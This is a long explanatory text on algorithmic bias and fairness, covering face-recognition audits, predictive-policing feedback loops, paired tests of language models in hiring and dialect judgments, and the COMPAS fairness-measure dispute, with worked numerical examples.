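Detecting label bias requires a measurement that does not depend on the decision suspected of bias. A benefits office can investigate a random sample of households and compare the results with its usual findings. For crime, surveys of victims include offences that never led to an arrest, although victims often cannot identify the offender. Both methods cost money, which is one reason developers settle for the records they already have.

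### Accurate records of an unequal world

Accurate data can still produce objectionable results, a problem Suresh and Guttag call historical bias. In 2018, women led 5% of Fortune 500 companies. An image search for "CEO" that showed women in 5% of its pictures would match that figure, but it might strengthen the idea that chief executives are men. Google changed its results to show a higher proportion of women.

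A system causes representational harm when it demeans, stereotypes or leaves out a group, and allocative harm when it withholds a resource or an opportunity, such as a loan. Accurate data can lead to both. Even a perfect record of every crime might show more crime in poorer neighbourhoods for historical reasons, and a model trained on that record would assign higher risk to the people who live there.

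Comparing the data with the world cannot reveal historical bias, because the two agree. Someone has to know how the pattern arose and decide whether the system should repeat it, and people will disagree about this more than about a faulty label. For example, a labour economist who wants to know what share of chief executives are women needs the actual figure, 5%. But designers who want to depart from the existing pattern can deliberately include a higher proportion of one kind of example than the population contains.

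The hospital case partly belongs here too, because its cost records were accurate and reflected a history of unequal access to care. But using costs to identify illness was also a measurement problem, and that part had a fairly simple fix.

### Too few examples

Under-representation, which Suresh and Guttag call representation bias, can happen in three ways. Developers may use data from the wrong place or time. Records from Boston may not suit Indianapolis, or Boston 30 years later. The collection method may also miss people, as when a hospital has test results for an infectious disease only from patients who seemed ill enough to screen. Finally, a group may be so small that even a correctly drawn sample includes few of its members.

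Suppose that a medical dataset contains 1,000 adults aged 18 to 40 and that 50 of them are pregnant, matching their share of the population. A condition affects 30% of people in both groups. The typical error in an estimate of that rate is the square root of (0.3 × 0.7 / the number of people), or about 1.5 percentage points for the 950 who are not pregnant and 6.5 points for the 50 who are. Even with a representative sample, then, the model's estimates are much less precise for the smaller group. Developers who want equal precision have to over-sample that group.

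Researchers widely used ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million labelled pictures, to train and test image software. About 45% of the pictures came from the United States, 2.1% from India and 1% from China. Suresh and Guttag cite work by Shankar and colleagues, who found that a model trained on ImageNet was much worse at recognising some categories, such as "bridegroom", in pictures from Pakistan or India.

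Counting the examples from each group will reveal a shortage, and so will measuring the model's errors separately for each group. But adding more people to the data will not help if the features contain too little information about them. Barocas and Selbst point out that employers rely heavily on the reputation of an applicant's university, which may reveal little about the skills a job needs. Members of some protected groups are less likely to have attended prestigious universities, so employers who use this feature will more often misjudge capable people in those groups. Employers could collect better information, but many will not because it costs more.

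### Face analysis, 2018 to 2026

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) did more than any other study to publicise under-representation. Buolamwini and Gebru tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that classified people in photographs as male or female. Existing benchmarks, the standard sets of pictures for comparing such products, were little use because most of the people in them were lighter-skinned (by their count, 79.6% in IJB-A and 86.2% in Adience). They built a more balanced benchmark from photographs of 1,270 members of parliament in three African and three Nordic countries, and sorted the faces with a scale that dermatologists use for skin type.

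IBM's product misclassified 34.7% of darker-skinned women, 12.0% of darker-skinned men, 7.1% of lighter-skinned women and 0.3% of lighter-skinned men. Microsoft's error rates for the same four groups were lower, at 20.8%, 6.0%, 1.7% and zero. Face++ misclassified 34.5% of darker-skinned women but fewer than 1% of men of either skin type. Results for all women, or for all darker-skinned people, would have hidden how badly all three products did on darker-skinned women.

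The old benchmarks help explain how the companies could miss this. Darker-skinned women made up only 4.4% of IJB-A, so a product that got a third of them wrong would have lost about 1.5 percentage points of overall accuracy. Suresh and Guttag use the case as their example of evaluation bias. The products were probably also trained on unbalanced data, but the study could not establish that because it tested them from outside.

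The companies replaced the products behind these results long ago, and guessing someone's sex is a different task from recognising who they are. In face recognition, the software compares two images and reports a match if they are similar enough. *FRTE Demographics*, a running table from the US standards institute NIST, covers many recognition algorithms and was last updated in March 2025. NIST sets each algorithm's similarity threshold so that it wrongly matches 3 in 100,000 pairs of different people overall, but the rates still differ by age, sex and region of birth. According to NIST, false matches happen mainly because two people's faces are anatomically similar, and they occur even when the photographs are excellent, so better cameras will not remove them.

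More recent figures come from Britain, where the National Physical Laboratory tested the software police use to search the Police National Database for a suspect's face. It measured the false positive identification rate, which is how often a search for someone who is not in the database returns a candidate. At a lower threshold, the rate was 0.04% for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people, according to a December 2025 news report in the AI Incident Database. The rate was 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men. The figures do not show whether unbalanced training data or something else about the software caused the gap.

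The Home Office said it had bought a new algorithm with no statistically significant bias and would test it early in 2026, according to Eastern Eye's *Home Office admits tech bias as facial recognition checks fail minorities*. The data protection regulator, the ICO, complained in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that nobody had told it about the problem before. The ICO called the fault "historical bias", apparently meaning only that the bias had existed for some time, which is not what Suresh and Guttag mean by the phrase. The police had known for longer, and Wilding and Boffey reported in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that forces had pressed to keep the biased version because a more accurate one produced fewer potential suspects.

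A false match can lead to a wrongful arrest. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* reports at least nine documented cases in the United States by March 2026. One of those arrested, Porcha Woodruff, was eight months pregnant when police held her for 11 hours over a carjacking, although video showed that the suspect was not pregnant.

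### Why deleting race or sex does not work

Removing the protected trait from the data may not remove the bias. The hospital software left out race and still underestimated Black patients' needs. Other features can carry the same information as the missing trait, which is called redundant encoding.

Suppose an employer has records of 100 men and 100 women who were equally qualified. Its managers accepted 60 of the men and 30 of the women. They ignored career breaks, which 10 of the men and 70 of the women had taken. The employer deletes the column for sex and trains a model to predict acceptance from career breaks alone.

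| | Men | Women | Accepted | Model's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No career break** | 90 | 30 | 54 + 9 = 63 | 63 / 120 = 0.525 |
| **Career break** | 10 | 70 | 6 + 21 = 27 | 27 / 80 = 0.3375 |

The model penalises career breaks, although no manager did, because a break makes it more likely that the applicant is a woman. If the employer accepts everyone with a score above 0.5, it will take 90% of the men and 30% of the women, a wider gap than the managers produced. It will also reject ten men because their records resemble those of most women. Collier's test at St George's, in which he changed the applicant's race and sex and watched the score, would not detect this bias because the model does not take sex as an input.

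If the model also uses a second feature, which 70% of women and 10% of men have and which is unrelated to career breaks within each sex, the difference between the average scores of men and women grows from about 11 points to 17. Of the applicants with both a career break and the second feature, 98% are women, and the model scores them 0.306, close to the 30% acceptance rate for women. Applicants with neither score 0.57, close to the men's 60%. With enough such features, the difference in average scores would approach the full 30 points that separated men and women in the managers' decisions.

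Real features are rarely so independent of each other, so a larger file may reveal less than the theory predicts. *How Redundant are Redundant Encodings* tested the idea on the health records of more than 7.7 million patients. Names and addresses helped predict race, but adding medical details improved the predictions very little, and the predictions remained far from certain. Deleting a trait can therefore remove some of its influence. An auditor can measure what is left by trying to predict the trait from the remaining features, but needs a record of the trait to check the predictions.

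Prince and Schwarcz (2020) distinguish proxies from other features that happen to correlate with a protected trait. They define a neutral-looking practice as proxy discrimination if it is useful to the discriminator at least partly because it harms the protected group disproportionately. Nobody has to intend this or even know about it. The career break in the example qualifies because it helps to predict the managers' decisions only by indicating who is a woman.

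A feature is harder to judge when it correlates with race but also predicts the outcome for other reasons. Barocas and Selbst describe Evolv, a company whose software predicted which employees would leave. Evolv found that the distance between home and work was one of the best predictors. A long commute is a good reason to quit, but in racially segregated cities distance can also indicate race. Evolv decided not to use distance as a predictor, though other companies did. Barocas and Selbst see no obvious way to decide how strong a correlation with race is too strong, or how useful a feature has to be to justify using it.

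Removing every suspect feature is not a good solution either. In *The Long Road to Fairer Algorithms*, Kusner and Loftus (2020) consider a parole model that leaves out ethnicity but includes the number of previous offences, which may reflect racial bias in policing and plea bargaining. They argue that most data have a similar history of bias, so researchers who rely on deleting features may have to choose between biased data and no data.

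## How bias enters through training, use and feedback

In June 2020 a Twitter user gave a pixelated photograph of Barack Obama to PULSE, a Duke University program that turns blurry pictures of faces into sharp ones, and it produced a picture of a white man. Many faces look the same once blurred, and PULSE's training photographs influence which kinds of face it produces. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, commented that "ML [machine learning] systems are biased when data is biased". He added that the same system trained on pictures from Senegal would make everyone look African. Timnit Gebru, who then co-led Google's AI ethics team, replied, "You can't just reduce harms to dataset bias."

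LeCun answered that he had meant only this case. In posts that The Gradient collected, he listed five causes of societal bias: the data, the features, the model's architecture, the objective and the way people deploy the system. He still thought data was the main one. Programmers used to design features by hand, but newer systems learn their own from raw pixels or text, which he believed left less room for the designer's bias. He preferred to correct bias by balancing the training examples so that each category appears equally often. The computer scientist Charles Isbell objected that a designer who relies on learned features can convey knowledge of the subject only by finding perfect data. Another researcher, Alex Rubinsteyn, pointed out that balancing the examples is itself an algorithmic choice.

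LeCun was probably right about PULSE. According to VentureBeat, an analysis of part of its training set found far more white men and women than Black women. Gebru had argued more broadly, in a tutorial that month, that fairness is about society as well as data sets and mathematics, so correcting the photographs would not settle whether anyone should use the software, or on whom. The exchange ended badly after LeCun urged her to discuss the matter unemotionally, which many researchers found condescending towards an expert in the subject.

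In one reply, El Mahdi El Mhamdi suggested that even with data on the whole American population, a system that minimised squared error would make almost everyone look white, while one that minimised absolute error might make more people look Black. Suppose that 80% of the faces matching a blurred picture are light, coded 0, and 20% are dark, coded 1. The single answer with the smallest squared error is the mean, 0.2, and the one with the smallest absolute error is the median, 0. In this simple case, El Mhamdi had the direction wrong, because absolute error favours the majority more. But the example does support El Mhamdi's point that the choice of error measure can change the result even when the data stay the same.

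### What training adds

Most training procedures minimise average error, and a large group counts for more in an average than a small one. Suppose a dataset contains 900 people from one group and 100 from another, and training could produce either of two models:

| | Errors in the larger group | Errors in the smaller group | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First model** | 45 (5%) | 30 (30%) | 75 |
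| **Second model** | 72 (8%) | 10 (10%) | 82 |

A procedure that minimises total errors will choose the first model, which is wrong six times as often about people in the smaller group as about people in the larger one. If the two groups counted equally, the procedure would choose the second model, because its average error rate would be 9%, compared with 17.5% for the first. LeCun's balanced training has much the same effect as counting the groups equally, so it would help here. But it would also cause 27 more mistakes about the larger group to avoid 20 about the smaller one, and people can reasonably disagree about whether that is worth it.

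Balancing the data doesn't fix a model's errors when the same facts mean different things for different groups. Suppose a blood test result indicates a 10% chance of disease in the larger group and a 30% chance in the smaller. A model that doesn't know which group a patient belongs to will predict 12% for everyone with that result, which is 2 points too high for the larger group and 18 points too low for the smaller. If developers balance the data, the prediction becomes 20%, which is wrong by 10 points for both. To get both right, the model needs to know the patient's group, or something else that explains the difference. Deleting the protected trait from the data could therefore make the errors worse.

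Hooker (2021), in *Moving Beyond "Algorithmic Bias is a Data Problem"*, gives a practical reason to examine the design of models as well as their data. Resampling or reweighting data is expensive, and it requires developers to know in advance which traits are causing problems and to have complete labels for those traits and all their proxies. A better design might reduce the harm without all this information.

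Compressing a model can introduce or worsen bias. Companies shrink neural networks to run them on phones and other small devices, by pruning, which sets many of the weights to zero, or by quantization, which stores each number less precisely. Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020), in *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, trained networks to decide whether celebrities in photographs had blond hair. Blond women made up 14% of the training pictures and blond men 0.85%. Pruning 95% of the weights reduced overall accuracy only from 94.73% to 93.39%, but the false positive rate rose by 49.54% for men and 6.32% for women.

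Those are relative increases, and the rates themselves give a less clear picture:

| | Men, before and after pruning | Women, before and after pruning |
|---|---|---|
| **False positive rate (not blond, classified as blond)** | 0.93% → 1.39% | 4.12% → 4.38% |
| **False negative rate (blond, classified as not blond)** | 62.7% → 67.9% | 19.1% → 26.8% |

The relative increase of nearly half for men is less than half a percentage point in absolute terms. The rare cases in this dataset were blond men, and the networks already missed most of them before compression. Pruning raised the false negative rate by about 5 percentage points for men and nearly 8 for women. So these error rates don't show that compression always harms the rarest group most.

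A second test gives the idea better support. Hooker and colleagues trained 30 networks at each level of compression and picked out the photographs for which the compressed networks' most common answer differed from the originals'. Photographs with uncommon attributes were over-represented in this group. The original networks got only about half of the group right, so compression mostly changed the answers in cases that were already difficult. Quantization to 8 bits changed the most common answer for about 400 photographs, compared with more than 5,000 for the 95% pruning.

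*Pruning has a disparate impact on model accuracy* (Tran, Kim and colleagues, 2022) attributes such accuracy gaps between groups to two factors. The first is how close a group's cases tend to lie to the decision boundary, the line between "yes" and "no". If they lie close to it, a small change to the network will flip more of them. The second is the size of the group's gradient, which measures how quickly the group's average error changes as the weights change.

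A short calculation shows why a small group can have a large gradient. Let *g₁* and *g₂* be the gradients of two groups with *n₁* and *n₂* members. When training reaches the lowest total error, the groups' pulls on the weights cancel out:

*n₁g₁ + n₂g₂ = 0*

With 900 people in the first group and 100 in the second, *g₂ = −9g₁*. A slight change to the weights then affects the smaller group's average error about nine times as much as the larger group's, and in the opposite direction. The change could also help the smaller group. Removing 95% of a network is not a slight change, so this can only be part of the explanation.

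### A new population, and officials with discretion

A model can also become less reliable when people use it somewhere new. *Key challenges for delivering clinical impact with artificial intelligence* describes software that distinguished benign from malignant moles about as accurately as certified dermatologists, but did worse on darker skin because most of the patients in its training images were fair-skinned. *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine* notes that a disease may also be more common at one hospital than at another.

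A difference in prevalence alone can cause problems. Suppose a model detects 80% of the patients who have a disease and wrongly flags 10% of those who don't. At an academic hospital where 300 of 1,000 patients have the disease, it flags 240 of them and 70 healthy people, so 77% of the flagged patients are ill. At a rural clinic where only 50 of 1,000 have it, the same model flags 40 of them and 95 healthy people, so only 30% of the flagged patients are ill. The model's false positive and false negative rates are the same at both sites, but a rural doctor who trusts a flag as much as the hospital doctors do will send many healthy people for further tests. The hospital's own evaluation wouldn't show this problem.

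In many settings, an official sees the software's score before deciding. Officials may follow the score for some people and ignore it for others, which is called selective reliance. Even if software recommended leniency for equal numbers of Black and white defendants, a judge who accepted the advice more often for white defendants would produce unequal sentences, which an audit of the software alone would not detect.

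One of the best studies of how judges use risk scores comes from Virginia. In the early 2000s the state added a risk score to its sentencing guidelines for nonviolent felonies, hoping to keep many low-risk offenders out of jail and prison. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) compared defendants just on either side of the cut-off, who were nearly alike except for the recommendation. Those who just qualified for an alternative to incarceration were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. The score therefore influenced judges, but fewer than half of all defendants recommended for an alternative avoided incarceration.

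Black defendants had substantially higher scores than white defendants, but statewide the researchers found no evidence that using the scores had widened the racial gap in sentences, though their estimates were too imprecise to rule out a moderate increase. Judges were already sentencing Black defendants more harshly before they had the scores. In the courts where the scores had the most influence, racial disparities did grow, partly because of the difference in scores and partly because judges there were more likely to be lenient with a high-scoring white defendant than with a Black defendant who had the same score.

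Age had a clearer effect. Young people are more likely to reoffend and so received higher scores, but judges often see youth as a reason for leniency. Adopting the scores raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants, and their sentences by 12%. In a simulation where judges always followed the recommendations, those increases were 15 points and 53%. Here judges' selective use of the scores protected young defendants from larger increases, although the journal version, by Stevenson and Doleac (2024), adds that strict adherence would have reduced incarceration overall.

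Kentucky's experience suggests that the way a court presents a score also matters. Judges there already knew whether a defendant's risk was low, moderate or high. In June 2011 a new law recommended that they not demand money bail from anyone below high risk. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) reports that just before the law, 90% of cases fell below high risk, but judges allowed release without money bail in only 32% of them. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) estimates that the recommendation alone made judges 30–40% more likely to waive money bail in cases near the cut-off, although the method of calculating risk had not changed. Albright's explanation is that a judge who follows an official recommendation gets less of the blame if the defendant commits another crime.

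The number of people who went home rose much less. The American Constitution Society (2018) reported that pretrial release of low- and moderate-risk defendants rose from 63% to 67%, whereas full compliance by judges would have added 37 points. The two results are compatible because some defendants pay bail and go home anyway. A forecast that assumes judges will always follow the software can be very inaccurate, whether it predicts benefits or harm.

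### Patrols that produce their own records

A model's decisions can also affect the data it learns from next. Gebru described this a year before the argument with LeCun, in *Oxford Handbook on AI Ethics Book Chapter on Race and Gender* (2019). A hiring tool trained on past choices favours people like those already hired, and its choices then become training data. Employers never learn how well rejected applicants would have worked, and lenders never learn whether the people they refused would have repaid.

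*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analysed the process mathematically for software that uses crime records to decide where to send patrols. In its simplest model, a city has two districts and one officer. Each day the officer goes to one district, chosen at random with a probability equal to its share of all recorded crime. If the officer finds a crime there, it is added to the records, but any crime in the other district that day goes unrecorded.

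Suppose that crime is equally common in both districts and that an officer finds a crime on half of all visits, but that the old records contain 60 crimes in the first district and 40 in the second, perhaps because police used to patrol the first more heavily. If the shares stay at about 60 and 40 over the next 1,000 days, the officer will spend 600 days in the first district and record 300 crimes, and spend 400 days in the second and record 200. The totals will then be 360 and 240, still 60 to 40. The new records will seem to confirm the old ones, even though officers accurately recorded every crime they found and found crime at the same rate in both districts.

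More years of data won't correct the split. If the first district's current share is *p* and an officer finds crime with probability *λ* in either place, the expected numbers of new records per day are *pλ* and *(1 − p)λ*. The first district's expected share of the new records is therefore *p* again, whatever *p* happens to be. Chance moves the share up or down at first, but each new record matters less as the total grows, and eventually the share settles. Ensign and colleagues use a standard result about drawing balls from an urn to show that its final value is a random draw from a beta distribution that depends only on the starting records:

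*final share ~ Beta(60, 40)*

The final share averages 60%, and about 95% of draws fall between 50% and 70%. If the starting records were only 6 and 4, the average would be the same, but the range would be roughly 30% to 86%. The true crime rates, which are equal, don't affect the final share.

Sending officers in proportion to the records is a fairly mild rule. A department that always patrolled the district with more recorded crime would spend all 1,000 days in the first district, and the records would end at 560 to 40.

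The model behaves worse if the crime rates differ even slightly. With an 11% chance of finding crime in one district and 10% in the other, the share of patrols going to the first will eventually approach 100%, although a proportional split would give it only about 52%. The first district yields more records per visit, which bring more visits, and nothing in the model offsets this. The process can take a very long time. If each district starts with 50 records, and ignoring chance, the first district's share would reach two-thirds only after about 150,000 recorded crimes across the two. The process is faster if the department discards old records, since recent patrols then count for more. In a simulation with estimates of drug use in Oakland, where old records gradually dropped out, patrols converged entirely on one of two districts over 1,000 days, although the estimates would have justified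 sending it only 56.7% of them.

Reports from residents weaken the feedback loop, because people can call the police from a district that has no patrols, but the loop remains as long as the software also learns from what officers find. The problem is therefore likely worse for drug offences, which police mostly discover themselves, than for burglaries, which victims often report.

Ensign and colleagues also propose correcting this by discarding a larger share of the records from places that officers visit more often. In the 60–40 example, the department would keep a random 40% of the 300 new crimes its officers found in the first district and 60% of the 200 they found in the second, which is 120 from each. The totals would then be 180 and 160, and the first district's share would fall from 60% to 53% and continue towards 50%. The correction assumes that officers find crime at its true rate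 wherever they go. If they stop and search people more readily in one district, its records will still be inflated, and the researchers acknowledge that the correction might then fail.

These results come from mathematics and simulation, so they can't establish how much any real department's patrols have drifted. They do show that a department can't judge its software by checking whether crime turns up where the software predicted it, because in the example with equal crime rates, crime would always turn up there.

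### Language models as judges of people

Employers and public services now also use large language models to summarise records or rank applicants. These models learn to treat groups differently in at least two stages. The first is pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next word in a very large amount of text. If writers tend to use different words near the name "Emily" than near "Lakisha", the model will assign different probabilities to the words that follow each name. It can learn associations with a dialect in the same way, even if the text never mentions race.

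Developers then tune the model, often by having people rate its answers and training it to give more of the kinds they rate highly. Raters usually mark down open stereotypes, so tuning can reduce a group difference. But it can also remove the difference only from the kinds of question that raters saw, or overcorrect and create a preference in the other direction. The company that deploys the model adds its own instructions, and the conversation also affects the model's answers. Murray-Rust and colleagues describe the result as a position laid down in layers. Knowing which model a product uses is therefore not enough to predict how it will treat applicants.

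The usual way to look for such differences is a paired test, the method Collier used at St George's. An auditor takes a real or invented document, changes only the name or another sign of group membership, and gives both versions to the model with identical instructions. If *s* is the model's score, the effect of the name is the average over many documents of:

*s(document with name A) − s(document with name B)*

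Many models give slightly different answers to the same input, so comparing one pair of files that differ only in the name proves little. Auditors also need several names for each group, because a name can suggest age or social class as well as race. The test misses bias that comes from other entries in the file, such as career breaks.

The psychiatry article *Sex and gender in digital mental health* describes a test of this kind by Rickman on 617 real long-term care records. Rickman changed the pronouns and other gendered words, left the clinical facts alone, and asked models for summaries. Google's Gemma tended to describe men's cognitive decline and fracture risk objectively, but to play down the same facts about women as emotional sensitivity and anxiety. Meta's Llama 3 showed no such gap. The wording of a summary could lead a care manager who relied on it alone to underestimate a woman's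 needs, even with no biased score involved.

*AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) tested five older models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The researchers gave the models statements in African American English and in standard American English, and asked what the writers were like. In one version, the paired statements had the same meaning. When the researchers asked directly about Black people, the newer of these models gave mostly positive descriptions. When the researchers supplied only text in African American English, without mentioning race, the models associated its speakers with more negative traits and less prestigious jobs.

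In hypothetical trials where the defendant's statement was the only evidence, the models chose to convict in 68.7% of cases with African American English and 62.1% with standard English. In hypothetical murder cases, they chose a death sentence 27.7% of the time with African American English and 22.8% with standard English. No court decides cases like this, so these figures don't estimate actual harm. The more lasting result is that human feedback improved what models wrote about race when asked directly but did not remove the penalty for dialect. A developer who tested only with direct questions would have missed that penalty.

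### Why hiring audits disagree

Researchers have run more paired tests on hiring than on any other use, and applicants have sued Workday, which supplies screening software. The tests don't all find bias against the same people. In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, Wilson and Caliskan (2024) tested three models that rank résumés by how closely their text matches a job description. The models favoured names associated with white people in 85.1% of tests and names associated with women in only 11.1%.

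Studies of chatbots a year later often found a preference for women:

- An, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models*, had five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, score about 361,000 résumés for entry-level jobs, with names assigned at random. Women got higher scores than equally qualified men, and Black men got lower ones. The researchers estimate that this would change an applicant's chance of being hired by about 1 to 3 percentage points.
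- Rozado (2025), in *Gender and Positional Biases in LLM-Based Hiring Decisions*, asked 22 models to choose between two suitable candidates, one with a man's name and one with a woman's, and then swapped the names. Across 70 professions, the models chose the woman 56.9% of the time.
- Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, added realistic details to the task, such as a description of the company and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The models they tested included GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Where bias appeared, it favoured Black over white applicants and women over men, with differences in interview rates of up to 12%.

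Some of the disagreement comes from the kind of model tested. The models Wilson and Caliskan tested measure how similar two texts are, and had not gone through the tuning that teaches a chatbot to avoid giving offence. This tuning may explain the later preference for women and Black applicants, but these audits tested finished products. Separating the effect of tuning from that of earlier training would require running the same test on a model before and after tuning.

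Bias also depends on the task. When the models Rozado tested rated each résumé separately, women's advantage became negligible. A forced choice can turn a tiny difference into a decision, since a model that rates one candidate 7.01 and the other 7.00 will choose the higher-rated one every time. The models also tended to favour whichever candidate came first in the prompt, which could decide an individual case even though it averages out in a balanced experiment.

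The headline figures also measure different things. Wilson and Caliskan's 85.1% is the share of their tests that favoured white names, not how much more likely white applicants were to get a job. The estimate from An and colleagues is a change in the chance of being hired, which is closer to what an applicant wants to know, but even that depends on the threshold. A gap of a few hundredths of a point hardly matters if scores are widely spread and the employer interviews half the applicants, but it can matter a lot if hundreds of applicants have almost the same score and only ten get an interview.

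Newer models have come out since these audits, and the results may not apply to them. An employer that wants to know how its system treats applicants would have to run a paired test with the model, instructions and cut-off it uses, and repeat the test whenever the supplier changes the model.

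## How fairness is measured and why the measures conflict

Changing the name on a résumé shows how a system reacts to a name. To measure how it treats whole groups, auditors compare its decisions with later outcomes, using one or more of several tests. In 2016, two of these tests gave opposite verdicts on COMPAS, a risk score used in US courts. Within a year, researchers proved that an imperfect score could not have passed both, because Black and white defendants were rearrested at different rates.

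### Comparing groups

Let *Y* be 1 if a person has the predicted outcome and 0 if not, let *S* be the person's score, and let *F* be 1 if the system flags the person. *G* is the person's group, *a* or *b*. Most of the proposed group measures are versions of these four:

- Equal selection rates, also called statistical parity, require the system to flag the same share of each group: *P(F = 1 | G = a) = P(F = 1 | G = b)*. One reason to want this is that both groups have an equal claim to the benefit at stake. Another is that the differences in their records come from past injustice. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, finds the measure well suited to hiring and admissions but hard to motivate for predicting crime.
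- Equalized odds require equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates: *P(F = 1 | Y = y, G = a) = P(F = 1 | Y = y, G = b)*, for *y* = 0 and *y* = 1. The idea is that people who turn out alike should have had the same chance of a flag. In lending, according to Edenberg and Wood, the aim is to stop a model from refusing creditworthy people because they belong to a historically marginalised group.
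- Equal positive predictive value, or predictive parity, requires a flag to be equally reliable for both groups: *P(Y = 1 | F = 1, G = a) = P(Y = 1 | F = 1, G = b)*.
- Calibration requires every score to mean what it claims in each group: *P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = g) = s*. Of the people in either group who score 0.7, 70% should have the outcome. Without calibration, as Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, point out, an official has an incentive to treat two people with the same score differently because of their group. Chouldechova uses a looser version, which requires only that the share be the same in both groups.

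All four measures compare averages, so a system can pass them and still treat individuals arbitrarily. For example, a lender could equalise its selection rates by accepting the best applicants from one group and picking at random from the other.

Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed a measure in 2012 that rules this out. Individual fairness rests on the principle that "similar individuals should be treated similarly". If *M(x)* is the set of probabilities with which a system gives each possible decision to a person with features *x*, it requires that for any two people:

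*D(M(x), M(x′)) ≤ d(x, x′)*

Here *D* measures how far apart two people's probabilities are, and *d* measures how different the people are for the purpose of the decision. If *d* is 0.02 for two applicants with nearly the same finances, their chances of a loan may differ by at most 2 percentage points. An ordinary cut-off at 0.5 fails this test because applicants who score 0.499 and 0.501 get opposite decisions. Choosing *d* is the hard part, because someone has to decide, for example, how much work experience makes up for a missing degree, and prejudice can influence that decision as easily as any other.

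Counterfactual fairness, which Matt Kusner, Joshua Loftus and colleagues proposed in 2017, asks whether a person would have received the same decision if they had belonged to another group. Let *F(a)* and *F(b)* be the decisions that a person would receive as a member of each group. For someone who is in fact in group *a*, the requirement is:

*P(F(a) = 1 | X = x, G = a) = P(F(b) = 1 | X = x, G = a)*

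The counterfactual test goes further than Collier's test at St George's, because it also changes whatever else would have been different. If a woman would not have taken a career break had she been a man, the test removes the break too. A model that penalises career breaks can therefore fail the test even if sex is not one of its inputs. But no record shows what the woman's career would have been, so an auditor needs a theory of what causes what, which the data can only partly confirm.

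### COMPAS in Broward County

The data behind the COMPAS dispute came from Broward County, Florida, where judges used COMPAS scores to help decide whom to release before trial. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains that reporters obtained the scores of everyone assessed in 2013 and 2014 and matched them to criminal records by name and date of birth. The scores run from 1 to 10, and Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, labelled 1 to 4 as low risk. ProPublica counted any higher score as a prediction of reoffending, and a new arrest within two years as reoffending.

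| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| **False positive rate** | 805 / 1,795 = 44.8% | 349 / 1,488 = 23.5% |
| **False negative rate** | 532 / 1,901 = 28.0% | 461 / 966 = 47.7% |
| **Positive predictive value** | 1,369 / 2,174 = 63.0% | 505 / 854 = 59.1% |
| **Base rate** | 1,901 / 3,696 = 51.4% | 966 / 2,454 = 39.4% |

ProPublica's charge of bias relied on the first two rows. Among people who were not rearrested, COMPAS had rated Black defendants as higher risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Among those who were rearrested, it had rated white defendants as low risk more often than Black defendants.

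Northpointe replied that the third row was the proper test. Of the defendants COMPAS flagged, about the same share of each race reoffended. The company called the difference in error rates "a natural consequence of using unbiased scoring rules" for groups with different distributions of scores. Other critics of ProPublica checked calibration, and Chouldechova confirmed that COMPAS was approximately calibrated by race. Some also objected that ProPublica had set its cut-off too low, but Chouldechova still found large differences in error rates at a higher one.

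ProPublica and Northpointe both calculated correctly, and both results come from the same counts. ProPublica grouped people by whether they reoffended and looked at how COMPAS had rated them, while Northpointe grouped people by their rating and looked at how many reoffended.

The difference in false positive rates could still matter a great deal to defendants. Chouldechova considers a simple policy that gives everyone above the cut-off the maximum penalty and everyone else the minimum. If the maximum is 12 months longer than the minimum, then among people who would not be rearrested, Black defendants would serve an average of about 2.6 months longer than white defendants (12 × [0.448 − 0.235]). This calculation assumes a high score leads to harsher punishment. Some federal courts instead use risk scores to decide who gets help avoiding another offence, so a false positive there may benefit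 the defendant.

### The arithmetic behind the dispute

A short derivation shows why the rows of the table are connected. Take a group of *N* people with base rate *p*. The number who have the outcome is *pN*, and the system correctly flags a share 1 − FNR of them, where FNR is the false negative rate. The number of people it wrongly flags is the false positive rate, FPR, times the *(1 − p)N* people without the outcome. If PPV is the positive predictive value, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives for every true positive. So:

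*FPR × (1 − p)N = (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR) × pN*

Dividing both sides by *(1 − p)N* gives the identity that Chouldechova published:

*FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)*

If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR, only the first factor can differ between them. The group with the higher base rate must then have the higher false positive rate. (The one exception is a system that never flags anyone wrongly, because its false positive rate is zero for every group.)

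Suppose two groups of 1,000 people each have base rates of 50% and 20%, and a system has a positive predictive value (PPV) of 0.8 and a false negative rate (FNR) of 0.2 for both groups.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| **People with the outcome** | 500 | 200 |
| **True positives** | 400 | 160 |
| **All people flagged** | 500 | 200 |
| **False positives** | 100 | 40 |
| **False positive rate** | 100 / 500 = 20% | 40 / 800 = 5% |

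A flag is equally likely to be correct in both groups, and the system catches the same share of people with the outcome in each. But a person without the outcome is four times as likely to be flagged in the first group as in the second.

Closing that gap makes another measure unequal. The system could raise the second group's false positive rate to 20% by flagging another 120 people without the outcome, but this would help nobody, and flags in that group would be right only half the time. It could instead lower the first group's rate to 5% and keep its PPV at 0.8, but it would have to flag only 125 people in that group and would miss 400 of the 500 who have the outcome.

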